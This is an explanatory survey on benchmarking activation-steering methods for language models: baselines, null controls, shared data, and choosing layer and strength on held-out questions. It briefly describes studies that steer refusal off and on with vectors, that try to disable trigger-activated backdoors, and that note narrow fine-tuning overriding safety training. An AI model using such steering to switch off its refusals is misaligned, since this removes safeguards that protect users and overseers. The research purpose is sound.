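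Even a method with the same name can shift when someone reruns it. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained LoReFT again with the language-modelling objective and printed the original scores in the same table:

| LoReFT | 2B, layer-10 targets | 2B, layer-20 targets | 9B, layer-20 targets | 9B, layer-31 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Rerun | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 |

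The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.07, up on the smaller model and down on the larger one. A 0.05 lead over a copied baseline score is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better. It is safer to rerun the baselines alongside the new method, and to check that prompting scores close to its published result before trusting the other results.

### What the software standardizes

Steering libraries save researchers from writing the edit themselves, but they don't necessarily provide a full harness for comparing methods. In AxBench, for example, the open-source library pyvene replaces activations with edited ones while a model built in the PyTorch framework is running, and AxBench's own code supplies the targets, training data, strengths and judge. Sun and colleagues built their hypernetwork on the same code and library, which makes their results easier to compare with the original AxBench results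 than those from an independent implementation.

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) connects steering to vLLM, a program for fast text generation. It handles both computed and learned vectors and can fetch SAE features from Neuronpedia. Users can restrict an edit to particular layers, positions, tokens or stages of generation. This makes it easy to give two methods the same edit positions, but users still have to set them to match.

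The main gain is speed. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with edits at all 28 layers and answers of up to 128 tokens, EasySteer generated about 8,990 tokens per second, compared with about 1,450 for the older library pyreft and 640 for repeng, also an older library. At those rates, the 70,000 answers that AxBench needs for one method at one layer would take up to about 17 minutes with EasySteer, 1.7 hours with pyreft and 3.9 hours with repeng. The models in AxBench are larger and therefore slower, but the relative speed matters for fairness because a researcher with slow code will be tempted to try fewer steering strengths for the baselines.

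*EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the process. Its methods share code for loading data, building vectors, applying them and scoring the answers. The scoring tools include LLM judges modelled on AxBench. Configuration files record the settings for each method. Users still choose the layer and the strength, and Xu, Wang and colleagues advise that middle-to-late layers usually work better and that a higher strength does not always help.

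| Software | What it standardizes | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| pyvene | how the edit enters the model | data, layer, strength, decoding, scoring |
| EasySteer | the edit, its positions and the generation engine | data, layer, strength, decoding, scoring |
| EasyEdit2 | data loading, the edit, configuration files and scoring tools | targets, layer, strength, which scoring tool to use |
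| AxBench code | targets, training examples, test instructions, strength selection, judge | the new method and how well to tune it |

Xu, Wang and colleagues' results show how much those remaining decisions matter. On Gemma-2 9B, 59.4% of answers were positive in tone without steering, 67.0% with an automatically written prompt and 72.8% with CAA. This reverses the AxBench result, in which prompting beat every activation method. Both comparisons used shared code, but they measured different things. In this one, a classifier scored only the tone of each answer, a separate statistic measured fluency, and nothing checked whether the answer dealt with the question.

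Before running the bridge task, a researcher can check the harness by setting every strength to zero and always taking the most probable token. An added vector or a LoRA multiplied by zero changes nothing, so these methods should reproduce the unsteered answer. If one doesn't, something else in the code differs, perhaps the chat template. Clamping needs a separate check, because clamping a feature to zero removes it instead of leaving it unchanged.

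## Choosing baselines: prompts, fine-tuning and null controls

Suppose a new steering vector makes a model mention a particular bridge in 70% of its answers. The method used to find the vector may explain the result, but the training examples might explain most of it, adding any vector of the same size might have changed what the model writes, or a plain instruction might have worked as well. Baselines test these other possibilities, so the right set depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

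### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | On the bridge task | Explanation it rules out if the new method wins |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | The question alone | The model would have mentioned the bridge anyway |
| One-line prompt | "Mention the Golden Gate Bridge in your answer." | One obvious sentence does the job |
| Prompt written by another model | A paragraph on how to work the bridge into any answer | The one-line prompt lost because of its wording |
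| Prompt with examples | The same paragraph plus some sample answers | The prompt lost because it had no examples to copy |
| LoRA | Small added matrices, trained on the sample answers | Cheap ordinary training on the same answers works as well |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, trained on the sample answers | LoRA lost because it can change too little |
| DiffMean | Mean activation with the bridge minus the mean without it | Simple averaging gives an equally good vector |

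The unsteered baseline matters most when the steering target is common in ordinary text. Laundry advice almost never mentions a bridge, so if a bridge is the target, the unsteered score is close to zero. But in the EasyEdit2 test of positive tone, more than half the answers were already positive without steering, so contrastive activation addition (CAA) gained only about 13 points.

A one-line prompt can be a very weak baseline. In CLaS-Bench, for example, one such instruction failed to make Llama answer in English. Prompting did much better in AxBench, which uses prompts written by GPT-4o-mini. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the same procedure, and their sample prompt includes the instruction "must always incorporate the concept of baseball into your responses".

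Fine-tuning baselines need their own hyperparameter tuning, because a LoRA trained at a poor learning rate is as easy to beat as a bad prompt. They also need the same damage tests as the steering methods. *Steer Like the LLM* cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow task can accidentally override a model's safety training.

DiffMean takes so little compute that almost any paper can include it, but beating it is weak evidence for a new way of training vectors. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than mean differences while preserving quality, and the AxBench scores for ReFT-r1 and DiffMean fit that view. A paper that proposes a new training method should therefore also test a vector trained with an existing one, such as RePS. Otherwise, the gain over DiffMean may come from training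 in general rather than from the new method.

### Giving the prompt an equal search

Steering papers usually report the best of many strengths but test only one prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each SAE feature, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, on 20 instructions, which gave 400 answers per feature. For prompting, they generated 20 answers from one model-written prompt and reported the average, on the grounds that prompting has no parameters to select. But the prompt's wording and position are also parameters.

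This imbalance favoured the SAEs, yet Jørgensen and Hansen still found them not fully competitive with prompting. That conclusion is safe because a better prompt could only have widened the gap. A narrow win for the SAEs would have been doubtful under the same set-up.

For the bridge task, suppose the vector gets 14 strengths and five development questions, as in AxBench. An equal search for the prompt looks like this:

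| | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14 strengths | 7 wordings × 2 positions = 14 prompts |
| Development questions | 5 | the same 5 |
| Answers to score | 14 × 5 = 70 | 14 × 5 = 70 |
| Final test | best strength, on new questions | best prompt, on the same new questions |

The seven wordings could be two one-line instructions, three paragraphs written by another model and two prompts with examples. Trying each one before and after the user's question gives 14 prompts. If the researcher also tries the vector at four layers, the vector has 56 candidates, and the prompt should get 56 as well.

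Giving each method the same number of tries only roughly equalizes the effort. Several of the 14 strengths will be too weak to matter or strong enough to ruin the text, whereas 14 sensible prompts may all work. But 14 paraphrases of one sentence cover very little of the range of possible prompts. It helps to report two scores for prompting, one for a single prompt fixed in advance and one for the best prompt found in the search. The difference between them shows how much the search improved the score.

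### The objection that prompting is an unfair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly to a vector at layer 20. On this view, a comparison with prompting partly measures how much instruction training the model received.

This hardly matters to an operator choosing a tool. The model already has the instruction training, at no extra cost to the operator, so handicapping the prompt would only make the comparison less useful. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the advantage of prompting is important for most practical applications. The same training can make the prompt less effective against hostile users, as the RePS results showed, but a test that includes hostile prompts already measures this.

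Activation methods also borrow from instruction training. ReFT-r1, for instance, learns from answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote when told to include the target. *Steer Like the LLM* goes further and treats prompting as activation steering that the model performs on itself. Heyman and Vandeputte take an answer that the model wrote under a steering prompt, run that same answer through the model with and without the prompt, and subtract at each token:

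Δ = activation with the prompt − activation without it

Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv at every token, whereas the change Δ that a prompt makes to the activations is large at some tokens and close to zero at others. When a prompt outperforms a steering vector, the result is informative even for someone who cares only about activation methods. It shows that a better change to the activations exists, although that change may have to vary by token and act at many layers.

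The objection is stronger when the question is what a model represents. A prompt may beat the bridge feature only because adding one feature at one layer is a clumsy way to use the model's knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the feature fails to represent the bridge.

A steering vector that beats the prompt still may not match a known feature for its concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared four steering methods on 950 concepts in the smaller Gemma-2 model. The gradient-trained vectors had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly at right angles to the SAE features for the same concepts. The SAE features could be at fault rather than the vectors, but either way, good steering was poor evidence of a match.

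Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, while their sum steered for an unrelated third one. Hewitt optimized the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that such directions exist, but not that they are typical. Still, the results make it risky to name a direction after the behaviour it produces at one strength, so claims of that kind need null controls.

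### How to build a null control

The simplest null control is a random vector with the same length, or norm, as the real steering vector. Suppose the real vector is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. The researcher draws three numbers from a normal distribution, say (1, −2, 2). That vector has length 3, so the researcher multiplies it by 5/3 to match, which gives about (1.7, −3.3, 3.3). The researcher then adds this scaled vector at the same layer and tokens as the real one, with the same strength. If the random vector works equally well, the effect came from the size of the added vector.

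In a real model, a random direction is almost always nearly at a right angle to the steering vector. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With 5,000 numbers per activation, the cosine between a random direction and the steering vector is typically around 0.014 in absolute value. Comparing the vector with random directions therefore tests only whether it beats directions that have almost nothing in common with it.

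Shuffling the labels gives a harder control. The researcher keeps the same texts and arithmetic but destroys the information about which text shows the target. For CAA, the researcher flips a coin for each pair and swaps its two members on heads, then averages the differences as usual and rescales the result. For DiffMean without pairs, the researcher assigns the labels at random and recomputes the two means. The resulting direction still reflects the format and subject of the texts, so it can reveal when a steering vector works for those reasons.

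Equal length is an imperfect match, because a model may be very sensitive to one direction and nearly ignore another. The alternative is to match how much each direction disturbs text that has nothing to do with the target. The measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities p without steering to its probabilities q with steering:

KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

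The KL divergence is zero when steering doesn't change the model's next-token probabilities. Suppose that after an unrelated prompt, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "a" a probability of 0.2, and steering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The off-target KL is the average over many unrelated prompts. For the bridge task, these prompts could be about tax forms or grammar, as long as none appear in the steering test.

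The researcher adjusts the strength of each random direction until its off-target KL equals that of the real vector. For small edits, KL grows with roughly the square of the strength, so a direction with a KL of 0.025 at strength 2 should have a KL of about 0.10 at strength 4. The researcher should not use the steering scores in this search, because that would tune the control on the result it is meant to check.

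### SteerCheck

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used all these ideas to audit one CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They added the vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and measured how far the model's preference between two fixed answers moved on 128 test items. They set every direction to an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11.

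The comparison used 320 directions from each of three null families: fully random directions, random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most, and directions computed from the CAA pairs with random signs (the coin-flip method). CAA moved the preference by 4.23.

| Null family | 95% of draws had an effect below | Draws that beat CAA | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 to CAA |
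|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Within the main eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Fully random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of CAA's. A reader who saw only a comparison with the unsteered model would have attributed all of CAA's effect to the sycophancy vector, including the quarter that random directions also produce.

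The p-value for a null family is (1 + k) / (1 + B), where B is the number of null directions and k is the number that did at least as well as the real vector. The p-value for random signs was 5/321, or 0.016, which is above the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. The other two families passed even after a correction for testing three families.

The random-sign control failed because shuffled directions can stay close to the real vector. If three pairs all have the same activation difference d and get the signs +, + and −, their average is d/3, and rescaling turns it back into d, so the supposedly uninformative control is the real vector. Real pairs agree less than this, but in Qwen they agreed enough for a quarter of the shuffled directions to have a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. The four that beat CAA had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Adding more pairs doesn't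 reliably fix the problem, so Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines, which can be computed without running the model again, next to the p-value.

They also grouped all 960 null directions by their cosine to CAA. Those with a cosine near 0.30 had 73% of CAA's effect on average, those near 0.49 had 85% and those near 0.90 had 97%. The exact opposite of the CAA vector moved the preference by −3.90. So the effect depends on direction, but many quite different directions produce most of it. This supports the claim that the vector reduces sycophancy on this test better than random directions do, but not the claim that it is the only sycophancy direction. The grouping covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and it mixes families of directions that differ in more than their cosine to CAA.

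The full test also required CAA to beat the null directions on its seventh-worst item out of 128, and CAA failed this against all three families. Luo and colleagues don't know how sensitive that part of the test is, so they don't treat the failure as proof of no effect. To check that a vector can pass at all, they tested one that makes the model continue English text in French. It passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but none of the passes held up when they allowed for a slight violation of the assumption behind the coin flips.

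Null directions can't separate the target from something that always accompanies it in the training pairs. Here, every non-sycophantic answer began with "No" and every sycophantic one with "Yes", so the vector might partly represent disagreement. To test this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They ran both models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting a wrong user. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like general disagreement than honesty. Even in the fourth, accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 51 facts to 50.

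### How many random directions, and what others found

A handful of null directions is too few because the number of directions limits how small the p-value can be. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found CAA well ahead of random, shuffled and KL-matched controls, but it used 20 directions per control and therefore treats its counts as descriptive.

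A single random direction is a risky baseline because it can have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction at a strength of 16 lowered the score for a target labelled SOCIAL by 6.6 percentage points. The real direction scored 23.7 points above the random one when added and 17.8 points below it when reversed. Compared with the unsteered model, it scored about 17 points higher when added and 24 points lower when reversed. The vector seems to work better when added in the first comparison and when reversed in the second, so a paper should report both comparisons.

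Random directions sometimes work as well as the direction being tested. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt) in 16 models. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than random ones, but one built from the trigger itself did better. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, a plane made from two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

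Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) report that perturbations at right angles to a steering vector worked nearly as well as the vector across several models and traits. This seems to conflict with SteerCheck, where nearly perpendicular random directions had only a quarter of the effect. Differences in the models, the traits or how each team chose its perturbations may explain the conflict. Both results are evidence against assuming that a successful vector is the only one that would work.

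### Neurons as an untrained baseline

Some directions need no training but still carry information about the target. Each of the thousands of neurons in a language model's layer adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models with these vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. They found that neurons steer "about as well as trained methods", among which they count SAEs, probes (classifiers that read activations) and steering vectors.

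This doesn't mean arbitrary directions work, because Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons by looking at which texts activate them and what they contribute to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. Although the neurons are untrained, this informed choice makes them a baseline rather than a null control. A matching null control would be a neuron picked at random or for a different target, with its strength tuned the same way.

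The result gives trained vectors a stronger baseline to beat. If a neuron already in the model steers as well as a vector trained on dozens of labelled answers, the training has added little to the steering. Training still helped with detection, where neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For the bridge task, a researcher could search for a Golden Gate neuron before training anything, and should count the neurons tried as part of the neuron method's search.

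## Giving every method the same data and information

A method can beat a well-chosen baseline because it had more data or information. On the bridge task, one method might learn from 144 sample answers, another might get only the words "Golden Gate Bridge", and another might use an existing SAE that contains a bridge feature. A table of scores alone doesn't show these differences.

### What a method may receive

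Methods differ mainly in five kinds of help:

- Labelled examples of the target. In AxBench, DiffMean uses 72 answers that express the target and 72 that don't. LoRA trains on the 72 positive answers and ignores the rest.
- A description of the target, which is all that prompting needs.
- A pretrained dictionary, meaning an SAE and usually a label for each of its features. These exist for few models. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested an SAE-based rival on Gemma-2 but not on Llama 2 or Qwen3, because they knew of pretrained SAEs only for Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1.
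- Training on other targets. Besides their main tests, Wu and colleagues trained a generator on ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 targets. It then produced vectors for new targets from their descriptions alone.
- Help from a stronger model. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes both the steering prompts and the positive examples.

Although methods can't all use the same inputs, they can all have access to the same pool of data and information. Each method uses what it can from the pool, and the researcher lists anything it gets from elsewhere. This table does so for Gemma-2 9B and the layer-20 targets in AxBench. "Search" means the search for a steering strength.

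| Method | Labelled examples | Other help | One-off cost | Cost per target | Added cost per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | none | description, GPT-4o-mini | none | writing one prompt | attention to the extra prompt tokens | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 | GPT-4o-mini | none | $0.008 of data, a training run, search | one vector addition | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 72 | GPT-4o-mini | none | up to $0.008 of data, a training run | none once merged into the weights | 0.602 |
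| Generated vector | none | description, 16,000 other targets | about $128 of data, 16,000 training runs, training the generator | one pass through the generator, search | one vector addition | 0.466 |
| DiffMean | 144 | GPT-4o-mini | none | $0.008 of data, one pass over it, search | one vector addition | 0.322 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | none | description, labelled SAE | training the SAE, labelling its features | looking up a label, search | one vector addition | 0.191 |
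| SAE feature chosen with examples | 144 | SAE, GPT-4o-mini | training the SAE | $0.008 of data, one pass over it, search | one vector addition | 0.186 |

The generated vector scored higher than DiffMean without any examples of the target, but the generator had learned from thousands of other targets, so the scores alone don't show that it is a better way to compute a vector. If the bridge is the only target, ReFT-r1 is the better choice because it scores higher and needs far less data and training. The generator saves one set of examples and one training run per new target, so it makes up for its own training only after about 16,000 new targets, unless someone else has already trained it.

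Searching for a steering strength can cost more than the training data. Testing 14 strengths on five development questions takes 70 answers per target, and the judge rates each answer three times. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens when Wu and colleagues ran their tests. If each rating uses 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the 210 ratings cost about 3 cents, more than three times the price of the training data.

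The compute needed per token depends on the edit as well as the method. Adding an SAE direction takes one vector addition, but clamping a feature also requires its current value. For the GemmaScope SAEs, computing that value takes one extra dot product. Some other SAEs keep only the highest-scoring features, so clamping one feature requires computing all of them. With 131,000 features and activations of 3,584 numbers, that takes about 470 million multiplications per token, or roughly 5% of what a 9-billion-parameter model already does.

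### Building one set of examples

Many steering methods learn from contrastive pairs. In each pair, as Feng and colleagues describe it, one response is good and its matched partner is wrong or poor. For the bridge task, the positive answer mentions the bridge and the negative one doesn't. A researcher can build a shared set like this:

1. Collect 72 questions on varied subjects, none of which appear in the development or test sets.
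2. Have one model write two answers to each question, one with the bridge and one without. Both answers should have about the same length, format and quality.
3. Vary where and how the bridge comes up, so that the examples don't all end with the same sentence about fog.
4. Check every pair, and remove it if the negative answer mentions the bridge or the positive answer ignores the question.
5. Save the pairs and give every method the same file.

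If each positive answer is paired with a negative one, DiffMean can average each group, a preference method such as RePS can compare the two answers in each pair, and LoRA can train on the positive answers. A prompt can include a few of the positive answers as examples, and an SAE method can use the pairs to choose a feature. AxBench does not pair its answers this way, and it uses the same negative examples for every target to save money.

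The source of the examples can matter as much as the method. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal vectors from seven datasets, each time taking the difference in mean activations between 128 refusals and 128 compliant responses. They added or subtracted each vector at layer 16 of two 8-billion-parameter models. A prompt counted as a success if any tested strength changed the response in the intended direction without ruining the text. The scores average the success rates for turning refusal off and on.

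| Source of examples | In Tülu's training data | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, rows used in training | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

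Changing only the dataset moved the score by 0.26 on Tülu and 0.29 on Llama. Two papers that use different datasets could therefore report a large gap between two equally good methods.

The table only weakly supports Bodin and colleagues' conclusion that a model's own fine-tuning data gives stronger vectors than outside data. HH-RLHF, an outside dataset, beat two of the three training datasets, and the CoCoNot rows that Tülu was not trained on worked as well as the rows it was trained on. WildGuardMix also came first on Llama, which has no known training overlap with any of these datasets. Some datasets probably just contain better examples of refusal.

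A baseline score copied from an earlier paper also depends on the data that paper used. Feng and colleagues took several of their Llama 2 baseline scores from earlier papers and reran other baselines. Readers need to know whether the earlier papers used the same pairs before treating the copied scores as a test of the method alone.

### Why the ranking can change when examples are few

Prompting and SAE features chosen by label use no examples, so their scores stay the same however many the researcher provides. Other methods improve at different rates as the number of examples grows, so one can overtake another.

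DiffMean with few examples suffers from noise in the averages. Let d be the length of the true difference between the two group means, σ the typical distance of an activation from its group's mean, and n the number of examples in each group. The cosine between the estimated vector and the true one is then roughly

d / √(d² + 2σ²/n)

Suppose d is 10 and σ is 40. With three examples per group, the cosine is about 0.29, so the vector points mostly in the wrong direction. With 72 per group, the cosine is about 0.83.

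Matched pairs reduce this noise. Much of the variation comes from the question, so when both answers share a question, subtraction removes that variation. If the differences within pairs typically lie 20 from their average, the noise term 2σ²/n becomes 400/n. Three pairs then give a cosine of about 0.65, and 72 pairs give 0.97. Unmatched examples therefore put DiffMean at a particular disadvantage when data are scarce.

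Feng and colleagues' method, AUSteer, scales at most 100 individual numbers in the activations instead of adding a whole vector. To choose them from the many candidates, it compares each number across pairs of positive and negative examples, counting how often the positive example has the higher value and how often it has the lower one. It keeps the numbers that differ most consistently in either direction.

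With five pairs, a number unrelated to the target has a 1 in 16 chance of differing the same way in all five. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, about 256 would match the target perfectly by luck, which is more than the method is allowed to select. With 20 pairs, the expected count falls below 0.01.

Training adjusts thousands of numbers at once, so a vector trained on only three sample answers may also learn their particular phrases along with the target. Wu and colleagues tested ReFT-r1 with 6 to 144 examples on ten targets, using three random seeds, and found that the gains from more data levelled off. But they tested only ReFT-r1 this way, so we can't tell from their results which method is best with six examples. A paper that claims its method needs little data should run every method at several sizes, such as 6, 24 and 144 examples, with several random draws at each size.

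### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

SAEs scored far below LoRA in AxBench, and researchers have since argued about whether the test was fair to them. The SAEs had one clear advantage, because every target came from the label of an SAE feature. Each target therefore had a matching feature, at least according to its label.

The labels were a weakness because they describe the texts that activate each feature, not what the feature does to the output. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the low SAE scores. In addition, the SAEs for the smaller model came from the base version of Gemma-2 but were used to steer the instruction-trained version.

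Wu and colleagues tried to compensate for the poor labels by giving the SAEs the same 144 examples as the other methods. For each feature, they took its highest value in each answer and measured how well that value separated answers with the target from those without it. They then steered with the best feature. The average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Equal access to data did not improve steering here because the features were selected for how well they detected the target.

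Arad and colleagues explain why in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some features mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly affect its output. One feature in the smaller Gemma-2 model responded strongly to the word "primary", and steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing after "primary". Another feature, which promoted "hair", led the model to write about a girl with messy hair.

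To find features that affect the output, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours when they convert it directly into token scores. They then amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The calculation needs no labelled examples and takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU.

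They applied this score to the AxBench targets for the 9-billion-parameter model:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, their rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, their rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, copied from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they filtered any features. At layer 31, the unfiltered rerun accounts for about three quarters of the gain. In their own code, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

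Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they drew different instructions or because LLM judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the ratings in a different order. Suppose one fluent answer praises the bridge but ignores the question, and another answers the question but leaves out the bridge. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings first, so both answers score zero and the average is zero. Arad and colleagues average each rating across the answers first, which gives 1 for the target, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, with a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it, so the LoRA scores copied from AxBench were calculated under a stricter rule.

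The filter also changes the set of targets, because each AxBench target belongs to one feature and is dropped with it. Arad and colleagues do not report how many targets remained. An operator who needs to steer a model toward the Golden Gate Bridge can't switch to an easier target, although they could take a low output score as a sign to try another method.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored them with and without feature selection in the same code. For layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, selecting features by output score raised the average from 0.142 to 0.255, a factor of 1.8. Arad and colleagues found a similar factor of 1.9 within their own code at that layer. The improvement therefore seems repeatable, but 0.255 is still far below LoRA's score in AxBench. This comparison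 also keeps only some of the targets.

Wang and colleagues also tested their own selection rule, which favours features that most change how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. It reached 0.289. But they tested several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, so part of the rule's lead may come from choosing the group after seeing the steering scores.

SAEs whose features were easier to describe did not reliably steer better. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs two at a time, the one with easier-to-describe features steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

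### Testing the claim that SAEs match LoRA

Jørgensen and Hansen made the strongest claim for SAEs in May 2026, when they reported steering scores close to LoRA's on Gemma-2 9B. They got these scores after replacing the automatic labels with tags that people had given to Stack Exchange posts.

For a tag such as "baseball", they looked for features that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but active in few other posts. They kept only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts and features with an output score of at least 0.001, then selected the 50 best feature-label pairs from the remaining matches.

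Some of their checks support the method. They tuned it on layer 32 and seven forums, and it also worked on layer 17 and four other forums. Features selected this way steered better than random features even when they kept their original automatic labels, so the new labels don't explain the whole gain. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

Prompting also improved on the new labels, but SAE steering nearly caught up with it on the rating for the target alone. If the new labels had only been easier for the judge to recognize, both methods should have improved and the gap could have remained. The narrower gap is good evidence that the features promote the topics in their new labels.

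It is much weaker evidence about LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench:

| | SAE result | LoRA score |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | tags that closely match an SAE feature | a sample of automatic feature labels |
| Labelled data | tagged forum posts | 72 answers per target |
| Layers edited | one, layer 17 or 32 | four |
| Strengths tried | 20 | one |
| Answers used to choose each strength | 15 per strength | none |

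The choice of targets is the most serious problem. Jørgensen and Hansen kept tags for which the SAE had a good feature, while LoRA was tested on whatever targets AxBench had sampled. Since prompting did better on the new tags, LoRA might do better on them too. AxBench's LoRA was also not the best available, since one with a different training objective and an adjustable strength scored higher on the smaller Gemma-2 model in the RePS results.

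Other differences probably matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate strength for each feature as an improvement, but AxBench already chose one for each target. This can't explain the gain, although a finer search for the strength might have helped. Clamping is also unlikely to explain it, because it scored lower than addition in AxBench. The choice of layer probably matters little too, since layer 32 is next to AxBench's layer 31.

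The result supports only the claim that, on Gemma-2 9B, SAE features that closely match a plainly named topic can steer towards it about as well as AxBench's LoRA steered towards different and possibly harder targets. This may not hold for other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

A rerun could settle the question by testing both the tags that Jørgensen and Hansen selected and a second list, drawn at random from the same forums before anyone looks at the SAE. LoRA, prompting and the SAE would all get the same examples, test instructions and judge, and an equal search for settings. Every tag would count towards the average, even if the SAE has no good feature for it.

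| Selected tags | Random tags | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| SAE matches LoRA | SAE matches LoRA | SAEs can match LoRA on ordinary topics |
| SAE matches LoRA | LoRA wins | SAEs match LoRA only where they have a good feature |
| LoRA wins | LoRA wins | The reported match came from comparing different targets |

Running only the half of this test that trains LoRA on the selected tags would still show whether the match holds on the same targets. At AxBench's prices, the examples for 50 tags would cost about 40 cents.

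## Choosing layer and strength without using the test set

Even when every method gets the same examples, researchers must choose a layer and a strength for each. Trying many combinations and reporting the best score makes almost any method look better than it is, because the best score is usually partly due to luck. Choosing the strength on the same examples used to report results gives an oracle score, while a held-out score comes from examples that weren't used to choose any setting.

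### Three sets of questions

To get a held-out score, a researcher divides the questions into three sets before running anything. On the bridge task, the procedure could go like this:

1. Build the vector from the 72 pairs of answers that every method receives.
2. Try each candidate layer and strength on a second set of, say, 50 questions, and pick the combination with the best score.
3. Freeze the method. Its layer, strength, edited tokens and decoding rule no longer change.
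4. Run the frozen method on a third set of, say, 100 questions and report that score, even if it is disappointing.

Anything else chosen using scores also belongs in step 2, including a prompt's wording, a LoRA's learning rate and the choice of SAE feature. Damage tests need the same separation. If researchers use arithmetic accuracy to help choose the strength, they have to measure the accuracy they report on different problems.

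Two versions of the same question should stay in the same set. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of vectors that reduce sycophancy, kept together pairs of questions that differ only in the order of their answers. Even so, only 85–88% of its test questions were absent from the data used to choose the steering strength.

The second set can take little work to make. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses 30 examples, written by the researchers, in which the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. In one, the system prompt requires at least ten words and the user asks for at most three, so a program can check which instruction the model followed. None of the 30 comes from the two benchmarks used for the final test.

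### Putting strengths on one scale

A strength of 10 can be too weak to notice in one model and ruin the text in another, because activations differ in length. Adding a vector of length 20 barely changes an activation of length 400, but it is a substantial change to one of length 50. Relative strength takes this into account:

relative strength = length of αv / typical length of h

The typical length is the mean or median length of unsteered activations at the same layer. If it is 100 at layer 10 and 400 at layer 20, a vector of length 20 has a relative strength of 0.2 at layer 10 and 0.05 at layer 20. A relative strength of 0.2 at layer 20 requires a vector of length 80.

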